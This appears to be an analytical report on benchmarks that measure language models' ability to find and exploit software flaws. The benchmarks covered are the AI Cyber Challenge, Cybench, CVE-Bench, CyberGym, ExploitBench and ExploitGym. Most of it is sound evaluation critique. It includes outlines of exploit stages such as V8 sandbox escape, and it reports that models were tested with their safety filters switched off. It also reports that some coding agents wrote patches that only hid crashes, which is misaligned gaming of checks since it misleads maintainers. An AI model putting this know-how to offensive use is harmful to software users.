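Language models helped most where a fuzzer gets no sign that it is nearing a flaw. Suppose the badge printer accepted only compressed files. Random changes to a compressed file usually break it, but a model that has read the code can write a script that makes a badge with an overlong name and then compresses it. Finalists used this approach to get past compression, URL encoding, text patterns and complicated file formats. They also benefited from knowing where to look. Fifteen of the 22 flaws that only they found were in delta scans.

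Zhang and colleagues give the language models most of the credit for finding these 22 flaws. Almost every finalist used the same kind of parallel fuzzing, and only a few had improved their fuzzers in other ways, yet most finalists found flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Fuzzing Brain is the clearest case because it had only ordinary parallel fuzzing and language models. The argument is good but indirect, because the researchers did not test it properly by rerunning any finalist's system with its language models switched off.

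The scores by language fit this pattern. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which relied heavily on language models, earned the most points for Java proofs, with 31.6 and 29.7. In C, Team Atlanta earned 52.6 and 42-b3yond-6ug earned 49.1, well ahead of everyone else. 42-b3yond-6ug built its system around traditional fuzzing and program analysis and spent only $1,100 on language models. The C scores are a less reliable comparison of methods because 15 of the 40 C flaws appeared after the second phase, when some rivals were failing. All but one of the Java flaws appeared earlier.

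Trail of Bits argued that language models were "money well-spent" because the two top teams spent the most on them. The order of finish is poor evidence for this, since there were only seven teams and so many breakdowns. The Java results are better evidence.

The models still failed at some tasks that people might expect a computer to do easily. The fuzzer and all the finalists missed two flaws in curl that required working through encryption or a series of bit operations. Zhang and colleagues say the models kept getting the calculations wrong and needed tools to check them.

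### Where symbolic execution went

Most of the 2016 finalists had used symbolic execution, but in 2025 only Team Atlanta did. It used the variant that starts from an ordinary run of the program, with an existing engine for C and a new one for Java.

Nobody can say how many flaws symbolic execution found, because it was one of many parts of Team Atlanta's system and Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately. The contest therefore offers no direct comparison between symbolic execution and language models. The other six teams left symbolic execution out, which suggests that they expected more from language models for the same effort, but doesn't show that they were right. A solver is good at exact arithmetic, which the models got wrong in curl.

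### A later system on the C flaws

In 2026, members of the Fuzzing Brain team tested a new system on the final's 40 C flaws. They report in *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that it found 36, compared with 30 for the plain fuzzer in the other analysis.

The new system divides the search among several agents. One agent examines a single function at a time, because models given many functions tend to overlook some. It describes each suspicious piece of code by the surrounding branches, since models often get line numbers wrong. A second agent checks the description, and a third tries to write an input that triggers the flaw. The system reports a flaw only if an input reproducibly crashes the program.

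The six extra flaws do not measure what language models add to fuzzing, because the new system also ran fuzzers and used newer models than the finalists, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its builders had competed on the same flaws a year earlier, so they may have known what kinds of difficulty to design for.

### Patches that pass every test

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler patching agents a working crash input for each planted flaw. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws, and a small agent made for security repairs correctly repaired 31. The finalists, which started without crash inputs, repaired 43 between them.

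The researchers read every patch that passed the automatic checks and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 were wrong, as were 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. An agent might, for instance, put an arbitrary limit on how many times an endless loop could repeat. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did in ways its tests did not cover. The two agents together used less than $350 of language-model time, while checking their patches took two person-weeks.

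Most finalists' patches failed less often, and the contest tested them against more crash inputs. Even so, only 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were accurate. Shellphish had 100% accuracy, perhaps because its system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch. It also scored far fewer points for patches than either of those teams, so either its strict testing lowered its score or its tasks were easier.

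Checking was also a problem in the report assessments, where the organisers sent out 13 warnings, five of them false. Systems that waited for a matching crash could confirm true warnings but never reject false ones. 42-b3yond-6ug asked a language model to judge the warnings and got 10 of 13 right, the best result.

### A crash was enough

DARPA's guide defines a vulnerability as something that enables "a harness-reachable crash". The 2016 final required more, since an attacker had to control the crash or leak a secret. On the badge printer, a name one letter too long would have earned full points if the added memory checks stopped the program. The system would not have had to choose which data to overwrite or get past any mitigation.

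Some of the planted flaws, including six in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, could do little more than make a program hang or run out of memory. Some other Java flaws let an input run commands or reach files outside its permitted folder. Proof of one of these flaws leaves an attacker with less work to do than proof of a memory error.

Some of the help that systems received was realistic. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and watch its changes as they appear, so an attacker could also run delta scans. These scans are much like the patch-based work of 2008, except that the change adds a flaw instead of removing one. The harnesses are less realistic because they call a chosen function directly, whereas a real attacker must find a way to get input to that function from outside.

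The flaws that nobody planted are better evidence about real software, but the sources count them differently. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues count 25 and report that the systems patched 12 of them. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers working on disclosure reproduced all 27 candidates.

Not every reproducible crash was a security problem, and some of the 27 fell outside what the projects regard as attacks. POI's maintainers, for example, warn users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so an input that only causes an exception doesn't count as an attack. Google's OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the flaws, and developers had fixed some before the reports arrived. Thirteen of the 25 in Zhang and colleagues' count were in PDFBox and POI, neither of which is on Woeste's list of affected projects.

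The contest is good evidence that language models had made automatic systems better at finding flaws by mid-2025, especially in Java and in recent code changes. It provides almost no evidence about whether those systems could have turned the flaws into exploits. The finalists had to publish their code, so an attacker could reuse the parts that find crashes, but would have to add the parts that build an exploit, which no team had any reason to develop for this contest.

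## Hacking puzzles and known flaws as tests of language models

The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge built language models into much larger systems, so it is hard to judge the models themselves from the results. Researchers had begun testing models more directly in 2024. They gave a simple agent either a puzzle from a hacking contest or a previously disclosed flaw, and counted how often it succeeded.

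### Forty puzzles with a hidden string

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional-level capture-the-flag contests held between 2022 and 2024. Some involve breaking a cipher, others attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. The agent gets a short description and some files, and many puzzles also have a server to attack. On a web puzzle, the agent may get a copy of the server's code containing a dummy flag, while the server holds the real one. The agent scores 1 if it submits the correct flag or if the flag appears in the output of its commands, and 0 otherwise. This test is easy to run and its result is rarely disputable, but it doesn't record how the agent got the flag.

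The contests also supplied a measure of each puzzle's difficulty, which is the time the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, and most teams would have needed longer.

The best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 puzzles. No model solved a puzzle that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Of the puzzles that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model.

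Because so many attempts scored zero, the team also split each puzzle into a series of short-answer questions, the last of which asked for the flag. The table shows the results for the four best models, with one attempt per puzzle.

| Model | Puzzles solved without questions | Puzzles solved with questions | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
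| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

A different model leads each column, and one puzzle is worth 2.5 points in the first two columns, so the order of the models means little. The questions could also reveal part of the solution. On one puzzle, GPT-4o failed to identify the file containing the flaw, but the next question named the file, and the model then captured the flag.

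These first scores were low partly because the agents worked under tight limits. Each had 15 rounds and could see only its last three steps. Most models could read 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and write 2,000 per round, or at most 120,000 tokens per puzzle. Small changes to the scaffold also affected scores. With three attempts per puzzle, giving the agent a fuller command line raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. The results are therefore good evidence of what these agents could do in 2024, but weak evidence of the models' limits.

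Cybench no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" it.

### A private suite in four tiers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its own puzzles into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. A model's score is its average success rate at each level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely do beginner-level tasks two years before the evaluation, and none could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks.

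The token budget also differs by level, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. The larger budget is about 400 times what most models could use on a Cybench puzzle, so the difference between 17.5% and 73% can't be attributed entirely to better models. The change within AISI's expert level is stronger evidence that models have improved, because the earlier models failed on tasks of the same difficulty.

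AISI does not publish its puzzles, which makes it harder for solutions to end up in training data. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, this means outsiders can't run the tests. They have to trust AISI's judgement of what counts as expert, and can't check whether the other 27% of attempts failed because the models were too weak or because some puzzles were faulty.

A score of 73% on the expert level still left room to distinguish between strong models. But AISI moved on to simulated networks because even its hardest puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines.

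### A GPT-4 agent and 15 disclosed flaws

Other researchers tested models on real flaws instead of designed puzzles. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent running GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of such flaws. A "one-day" vulnerability is a disclosed flaw that some systems have not yet patched. The agent's code was only 91 lines long. The agent could use a web browser, a command line and a search engine, and it received each flaw's public CVE description.

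The set had 15 flaws, mostly in websites and web software, and GPT-4 exploited 13 of them at least once in five tries. Its success rate per try was 40%. If every try had a 40% chance, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time, so the two figures are roughly consistent. But the sample is so small that, even if the team had drawn the flaws at random, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

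The team used only open-source software and dropped every flaw it couldn't reproduce, so the remaining flaws were not a random sample. Flaws that are easy to reproduce in a laboratory may well be easier to exploit too.

Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, scored zero, as did two open-source vulnerability scanners. The scanners are a weak comparison because they look for flaws but don't exploit them on their own, and the team couldn't run them on several of the targets.

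Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7%. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. But the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those, so the description most likely helped with exploitation as well, by explaining what the attack had to do.

Without a description, the agent also had to choose which kind of attack to try, and it tended to stick with one instead of trying others.

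### What the critics said

The security researcher Chris Rohlf, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, objected that the team had not released its prompts, its code or the model's outputs. He also looked for the flaws online and found public exploits for 11 of them, all of which he considered very simple. Fang and colleagues had stressed that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, but Rohlf pointed out that this matters little if the agent can search the web.

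His objection also suggests another explanation for the fall to 7%. An agent that knows a flaw's name and description can look up how to exploit it, but without them it doesn't know what to search for. Adapting other people's exploits is a useful skill that a real attacker could use too, but it is different from working out an attack from a description. Without the agent's logs, nobody outside the team could tell how often it had done each.

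A second critic, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Gregory (2024) that 87% might be an overstatement because the result depends on the number of tries and the type of system. He said that, as a reviewer, he would have rejected the claim for generalising too much. The paper reported the rate for single tries, but its abstract gave only the higher figure.

The paper addressed part of the complaint about secrecy. OpenAI had asked the team not to publish the prompts, and the team offered to share them on request. The group's next study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), addressed two more of the objections, though the group did not present it as a reply. The team used 14 web flaws, all newer than GPT-4's training data, and checked by hand that the agents did not look them up. The agents got no description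 of the flaws. The system used several agents rather than one: a planner that explored the website, a manager, and six specialists in different kinds of web attack.

The system in the second study exploited 42% of the flaws in five tries and 18% per try. In five tries, a single GPT-4 agent exploited about half as many without descriptions and about 75% of the flaws with them. So an agent could exploit some flaws without a description or a public write-up, though a far smaller share than the 87% in the first study. At least four of the 14 flaws were also in the first study's set, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

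"Zero-day" in the title normally means a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Here it means only that the testers didn't tell the agent about the flaw. People had already found each flaw and confirmed that they could exploit it, so every site the agent searched had an exploitable flaw. The testers also gave the agent log-in details when an attack required an account.

### CVE-Bench and its eight ways to win

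The same group's next test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), was larger and had an automatic grader. It uses 40 flaws in web applications, taken from the US government's vulnerability database, all rated critical and published within six weeks in 2024. The applications include online shops, a mail server and several AI tools. The team spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw, setting up the application and building a reference exploit to prove that an attack could succeed.

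An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals. It can:

- make the site unresponsive
- read secret files
- create a file on the server
- read a secret table in the database
- change the database
- log in as the administrator
- give an ordinary account more privileges
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address

If the badge printer ran as a website, an agent would get the same credit for taking it down as for reading every visitor's details. This makes grading simple, but the success rate counts attacks of very different severity equally.

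In the "one-day" variant, the agent receives the flaw's published description, and in the "zero-day" variant, it receives only the site's address and the list of goals. The first tests used GPT-4o with three scaffolds and five tries per task. The best scaffold exploited about 10% of the flaws in the zero-day variant. For the one-day variant, the paper gives both 13% and 25% as the best result. The 13% figure is probably right, since *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that used the benchmark, lists 12.5%, or five of the 40 flaws.

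One scaffold did better without the description of the flaw than with it. Without it, the scaffold sometimes found an easier flaw than the one the testers had chosen. In a payroll application, for example, it got in through the login form, while the flaw described in the database entry was on another page. The grader checks whether the agent achieved a goal, not which flaw it used. The difference wouldn't matter to a real attacker, but it means the score no longer measures how well agents exploit the 40 chosen flaws.

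The Cybench scaffold did worst, with a success rate of 2.5% in five tries even with the description. Zhu and colleagues explain that it was designed for puzzles with a clear target, while their tasks require much more exploration. Many of another scaffold's successes came from using an existing tool that automates one common kind of database attack. A CVE-Bench score therefore partly measures the tools that come with the agent.

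In February 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *CyberEvolver*. OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks and gave the model neither a description nor the source code. If the model had failed all six missing tasks, it would still have scored about 77%, so leaving them out can't explain most of the rise since 2025. A bigger concern is that OpenAI used the original version of the test, in which an audit by Zhu, Jin and colleagues found grading faults that had inflated scores. Version 2.0 fixed those faults, and version 2.1 required code execution where uploading a file had previously counted as a success. A model that scores 90% on the original version might score noticeably lower on version 2.1.

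### CyberGym and the crash that has to disappear

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is far larger, with 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which keeps the input that revealed each flaw and records when developers fix it. This let the team build tasks largely automatically. The team used a language model to turn the developers' notes on each fix into a description, typically about 24 words long.

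In the main version of the test, the agent gets this description, the source code from before the fix, and a copy of the program to try inputs on. The typical project has almost 390,000 lines of code. The agent must produce an input that makes the program crash when run with added memory checks. The testers then run the same input on the patched version, which must not crash.

Suppose the description says that the badge printer fails to check the length of speakers' names. If an agent sends a file with an overlong speaker's name, the old version crashes and the patched version rejects the file, so the agent scores. If the agent instead triggers an unrelated flaw in how the printer reads badge numbers, both versions crash and the agent scores nothing, even though the flaw is real.

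CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much information the agent gets. At level 0 the agent gets no description of the flaw, and GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws, compared with about 9% at level 1, the main version, which includes a description. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch, which makes the task similar to the patch-based work of 2008. GPT-4.1 did much better with this extra information.

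Like the AI Cyber Challenge, CyberGym counts a crash as success at every level, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could build an exploit.

### From 18% to near saturation

In the first tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the full set, at 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws when it could reason at length, but only 7.7% otherwise. Models tuned specifically for software engineering scored 2% or less. Most successes came on flaws that a very short input could trigger. About two thirds of the flaws had a known crash input longer than 100 bytes, and on these the agents succeeded only around 10% of the time.

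Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four different scaffolds. They scored about the same individually, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. The team takes this as a sign that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. But running one scaffold four times would also have solved more tasks than running it once, so some of the gain is probably luck.

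By June 2026, Epoch AI listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 74% and considered the test essentially saturated by Mythos Preview. Some of the rise comes from looser limits. The first agents had to stop after 100 steps, while the tests in *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes the training of several hacking models, set no limit on turns. The paper also compares its own measurements of open models with figures that developers reported for closed ones, so small differences between the two groups may reflect the set-up. But differences in set-up alone can't plausibly explain a rise from 18% to 74%. GPT-5's much smaller jump, from 7.7% to 22.0%, came within the same limit of 100 steps.

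### Which flaw did the model hit?

In the first tests, agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed the program after the patch. Thirty-five of them also crashed the latest version, and the team traced these to nine previously unreported flaws. In another 18 cases, the agent had hit the intended flaw, but the developers' original patch had not fully fixed it. The team corrected those tasks.

Requiring that the patched version not crash is stricter than the grading in many other tests, but it can still give wrong results in both directions. An agent that finds a different flaw gets no credit, and it may not know it has failed, because it can try its input only on the old version, where a crash looks like success. A patch can also hide a second flaw. If the patched badge printer rejects every overlong name at the start, an input that used an overlong name to trigger a different mistake later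 on will no longer crash it, and the agent will get credit for the wrong flaw. The team reduced this risk by removing fixes whose notes mentioned several problems.

Epoch AI thinks missed credit is a serious problem for recent models. It points out that the prompt doesn't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. It also cites Anthropic as saying that frontier models can crash the program in at least 95% of the tasks if any flaw counts. A model might therefore score 80% on CyberGym while causing a crash almost every time. The lost points would reflect how closely it followed the description, not how well it could find and trigger flaws.

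Wang and colleagues also offer evidence that CyberGym scores predict how well models find new flaws. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects without a description of any flaw. GPT-5, which had scored higher on CyberGym, found 22 new flaws, and GPT-4.1 found seven. This is encouraging, but with only two models, the two rankings would match half the time by chance.

### Public solutions in training data

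A model's training data may include the patch for a known flaw or a player's solution to a puzzle. Testers call this contamination or leakage.

Zhang and colleagues cite results from another set of puzzles, in which a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a university contest's 2022 final but scored no points on the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended. The 2023 final may have been harder, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

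In the first Cybench results, nearly all the puzzles solved by models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet were newer than those models' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had training data up to April 2024 and the highest score, so leakage may have contributed to its lead, though not to the other models' scores.

The usual check is to compare a model's success on flaws from before and after the end of its training data. Wang and colleagues did this for four models on CyberGym.

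| Model | Success on older flaws | Success on newer flaws | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | 0.77 |

Three of the four models did no better on older flaws than on newer ones, so leakage was probably not a large factor in 2025. But the fourth, GPT-4.1, did noticeably worse on newer flaws, and the groups of newer flaws are too small to rule leakage out. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 11 successes out of 88 on newer flaws, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 21%.

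The team also argues that the reasoning needed to build a crash input is not available online for models to learn. That may be true, but the patches are public, and a patch often reveals most of what an attacker needs to know.

This check doesn't work for later models. The newest flaw in CyberGym became public in April 2025, so if a model has more recent training data, the benchmark has no newer flaws to test it on. Nobody can then tell from the benchmark alone how much of a score of 74% or more comes from memory. A private suite such as AISI's reduces the problem, as does using only very recent patches.

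### How a test saturates below 100%

Cybench has a working solution for every puzzle, so in principle a model could score 100%. CyberGym's descriptions are less reliable. When people checked 300 of them, they found the automatic filter for uninformative descriptions had been right 96% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them, and treats 95% as the highest possible score. By that estimate, a model that scores 90% has solved almost 95% of the solvable flaws. Epoch AI suspects the true maximum is lower still, because of the crashes in the wrong place.

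As scores near the ceiling, more of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks and bad luck. A better model can't do much about either, so its score hardly rises. Small tests are also noisy. For a model that solves 95% of Cybench, the choice of 40 puzzles alone gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, larger than most of the differences left to measure. CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, is much less noisy, but adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't raise its ceiling.

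These tests were most informative while models failed most of them. In 2024, they showed that simple agents could solve short puzzles and exploit some disclosed flaws, but rarely succeeded without a description of the flaw. By the spring of 2026, Cybench and CyberGym could no longer measure how far ahead the strongest models were, though they can still be useful for weaker ones. *Feyospace-v1* uses a sample of 200 CyberGym tasks to follow models during training, and treats tests of full exploit development as a way to find its models' limits.

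Newer tests on known flaws require more than causing a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers repair as well as discovery. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and without human help the model built working exploits that achieved code execution for eight of them. The company notes that a real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

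## ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test for working exploits

Two tests published in May 2026 measure whether language models can do more than crash a program. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in one heavily defended program and records how far a model gets with each. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in three kinds of software and records only whether the attack worked. David Brumley, whose group built the early exploit generators AEG and Mayhem, wrote ExploitBench with one co-author. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came first on both tests, but its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranges from very large to slight depending on the measure.

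### Forty-one flaws in a browser engine

All of ExploitBench's flaws are in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome and several other browsers. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, even if it has already patched the flaw. Lee and Brumley kept V8's standard defences on. The most important one here is the V8 sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a page's objects. An attacker who corrupts an object can do damage only within that memory, unless he finds a way out of the sandbox.

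The agent receives a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, V8's source code and debugging tools. It has 300 turns and can submit unlimited attempts. The 16 steps fall into five tiers, and each model made three runs at each flaw. For each tier, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model completed at least one step in any run. It lists the last tier's two steps separately.

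| Tier | Steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
| Primitives inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Primitives outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing where the program goes next | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
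| Code execution | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 flaws, typically in two of its three runs on each. None of the eight public models did so on any flaw in this setting, and of those, only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox. Mythos Preview's average run cost $204, so each exploited flaw cost about $1,400, including failed runs. That is well below Google's bounty, though to collect it an attacker must also make the exploit work on Google's own servers.

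One of Mythos Preview's exploits followed a plan that Lee and another exploit developer had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, public exploits for the same flaw depended on luck, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time.

Cheng and colleagues compare reaching the top step to taking over a single browser tab. The attacker would still have to get through further defences to control the rest of the user's computer.

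### Why a fresh secret is hard to fake

ExploitBench makes an agent prove that it can read a program's memory, because the agent's claim may be wrong. On the badge printer, the grader would put a new random number somewhere in the server's memory, tell the agent the address, and ask for the number. An agent that can read any address will answer correctly, while any other agent has to guess, with one chance in 4.3 billion of being right if the number is 32 bits long.

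The number changes every time, so an answer copied from an earlier attempt or a published exploit is useless. ExploitBench also runs the check three times, with the memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit only if all three succeed. The chance of guessing correctly all three times is about 1 in 10^29. The 2016 contest had a looser check, which one team passed with a random guess.

The grader tests other abilities the same way. To test memory writes, it picks a random value and a place to put it. To test control of the program, it picks a random address for the program to jump to. Agents submitted 429 attempts with a hardcoded memory address, and none earned credit.

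A secret proves that the agent has an ability, but not which flaw provided it. For the triggering tier, the grader also runs the attempt on the repaired version, which largely establishes whether the agent used the intended flaw. For the higher tiers, Lee and Brumley describe judging the attempt by what it does on the faulty version, so an agent could apparently earn credit by exploiting a different flaw in that old copy of V8. Their claim that the checks are "aligned by design" therefore seems fully true only of the triggering tier.

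### What a crash count would have hidden

If ExploitBench had counted only triggered flaws, much as CyberGym does, Mythos Preview would have scored 90% and GPT-5.5 66%. Those scores would have shown that Mythos Preview was well ahead, but not that it could take over the engine on almost half the flaws while GPT-5.5 could do so on none.

The other models would also have ranked differently. GPT-5.5 triggered more flaws than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gained primitives inside the sandbox on fewer. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 flaws and got nothing from them, while GLM-5.1 triggered 13 and gained primitives on three.

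Some flaws hardly ever cause a crash. V8 contains a compiler that translates a page's code into machine instructions, and a flaw there may just produce the wrong instructions. In one run on a different kind of flaw, Mythos Preview could read and write memory inside the sandbox before it submitted an input that met the test's definition of a crash. This fits Heelan's complaint that crash inputs are a poor starting point for exploits.

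Graded scoring also shows where models get stuck. Four public models regularly gained primitives inside the sandbox but then failed to escape it. Escaping was also the hardest step for Mythos Preview. It escaped on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained primitives inside the sandbox, then reached code execution on 18 of those 21. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview escapes almost every time, but they seem to be considering only the 21 flaws on which it did.

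### Coaching and scaffolds

In a second setting, the scaffold sent the models automatic messages. It prompted a model to submit whatever it had if the model had submitted nothing for 50 turns, to concentrate on the best result still within reach when a quarter of the turns remained, and to carry on if it stopped early. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* calls these messages "human hints", but no person was involved.

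With the messages, GPT-5.5 gained primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. About three times as many technical failures also cut Gemini's runs short, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop. Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but reached code execution on 16 instead of 18. Cheng and colleagues combine the two settings and report code execution on 21 flaws. Mythos Preview's headline result could therefore be 16, 18 or 21, but the 21 is based on six runs per flaw instead of three.

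Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own command-line tool, which cut the cost per run from $51 to $10. The model gained primitives inside the sandbox on 20 flaws and reached code execution on one (Cheng and colleagues count two on the public leaderboard). On the flaw it exploited, GPT-5.5 had already completed every step except the last without Codex. Even with the better scaffold, it remained far behind Mythos Preview.

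### ExploitGym's 898 flaws

ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, is broader than ExploitBench, with 520 flaws from 161 open-source projects such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, another 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent gets a crash input and a description of the flaw but, unlike in ExploitBench, no patch. In the main experiment, it has two hours and one attempt, with the standard defences turned off.

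An attack succeeds only if it retrieves the random secret and a judging agent decides it used the intended flaw. In an audit of 58 successful attacks, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with human experts every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times.

The developers switched off their safety filters for these tests. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. The results therefore show what the models can do without filters, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

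| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Exploited any flaw | Intended flaws still exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 31% more of the intended flaws than GPT-5.5, but its lead shrinks to 8% if any flaw counts. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 intended flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12. This looks very different from a result of 18 to none.

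The defences explain much of the difference. For the last column, Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview then had more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.5. On V8 alone, turning on the defences reduced Mythos Preview's successes from 38 to 17 and GPT-5.5's from 27 to 3. So the two tests' results for these models are largely consistent when they measure the same thing.

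In one example with the defences switched off, GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed a debug build of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary build. The model found the bug behind the crash and used it to gain full code execution. It could no longer do so when the researchers switched the defences back on.

The newer Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, mainly because it often concluded that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. It used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed per task, so its score of 7 partly measures its tendency to stop early. ExploitBench's prompt tells models not to give up, which may be one reason Opus 4.7 looks stronger there.

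### How many of the flaws anyone could exploit

Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. Wang and colleagues say that some may be impossible to exploit and that they don't have a working exploit for each one, and they don't estimate the exploitable share. All their runs together, including some that lasted six hours, exploited 239 flaws, so the share is at least 27%. A score of 157 successes, or 17% of all the flaws, could therefore be anywhere from a sixth to well over half of the exploitable ones.

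ExploitBench has less of this problem because its flaws came from a list of V8 exploits, according to Cheng and colleagues. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws came from a fuzzer, and models did better on the flaws that people had reported. This probably explains much of the difference between Mythos Preview's 44% on ExploitBench and its 9% on ExploitGym's V8 flaws with the defences on, though the tests also differ in the help and time they allow. Neither figure can be taken as the chance that the model could exploit a randomly chosen V8 flaw.

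### Anthropic's part in the tests

Mythos Preview was not public, and Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave the results and transcripts to the researchers, who checked them. Lee and Brumley instead write that Anthropic provided free use of the models but had no involvement in the measurements.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Cheng and colleagues say all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Only the Claude judge assessed these runs. In the audit, that judge wrongly passed 2 of the 28 attacks that used some other flaw. At the same rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate.

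### Turns or minutes

Lee and Brumley limit turns because prices and server speeds differ between companies. Their main evidence against ExploitGym's time limit is that the number of turns varies eightfold between models.

That figure overstates the problem. It appears to compare GPT-5.4, which averaged 444 calls to the model per task, with Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged only 54 because it gave up early. Dividing each model's calls by its time gives 4.3 calls a minute for GPT-5.4 and 3.8 for Opus 4.7, so they ran at almost the same speed. Across all seven models, the fastest was about 2.6 times as fast as the slowest.

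Models also differ in how much they do per turn. Lee and Brumley found that the amount of text a model produces per turn varies about threefold, and their prompt encourages models to use several tools at once. A model that does more per turn can do more within the 300-turn limit, so the turn limit seems to favour some models about as much as the time limit favours others.

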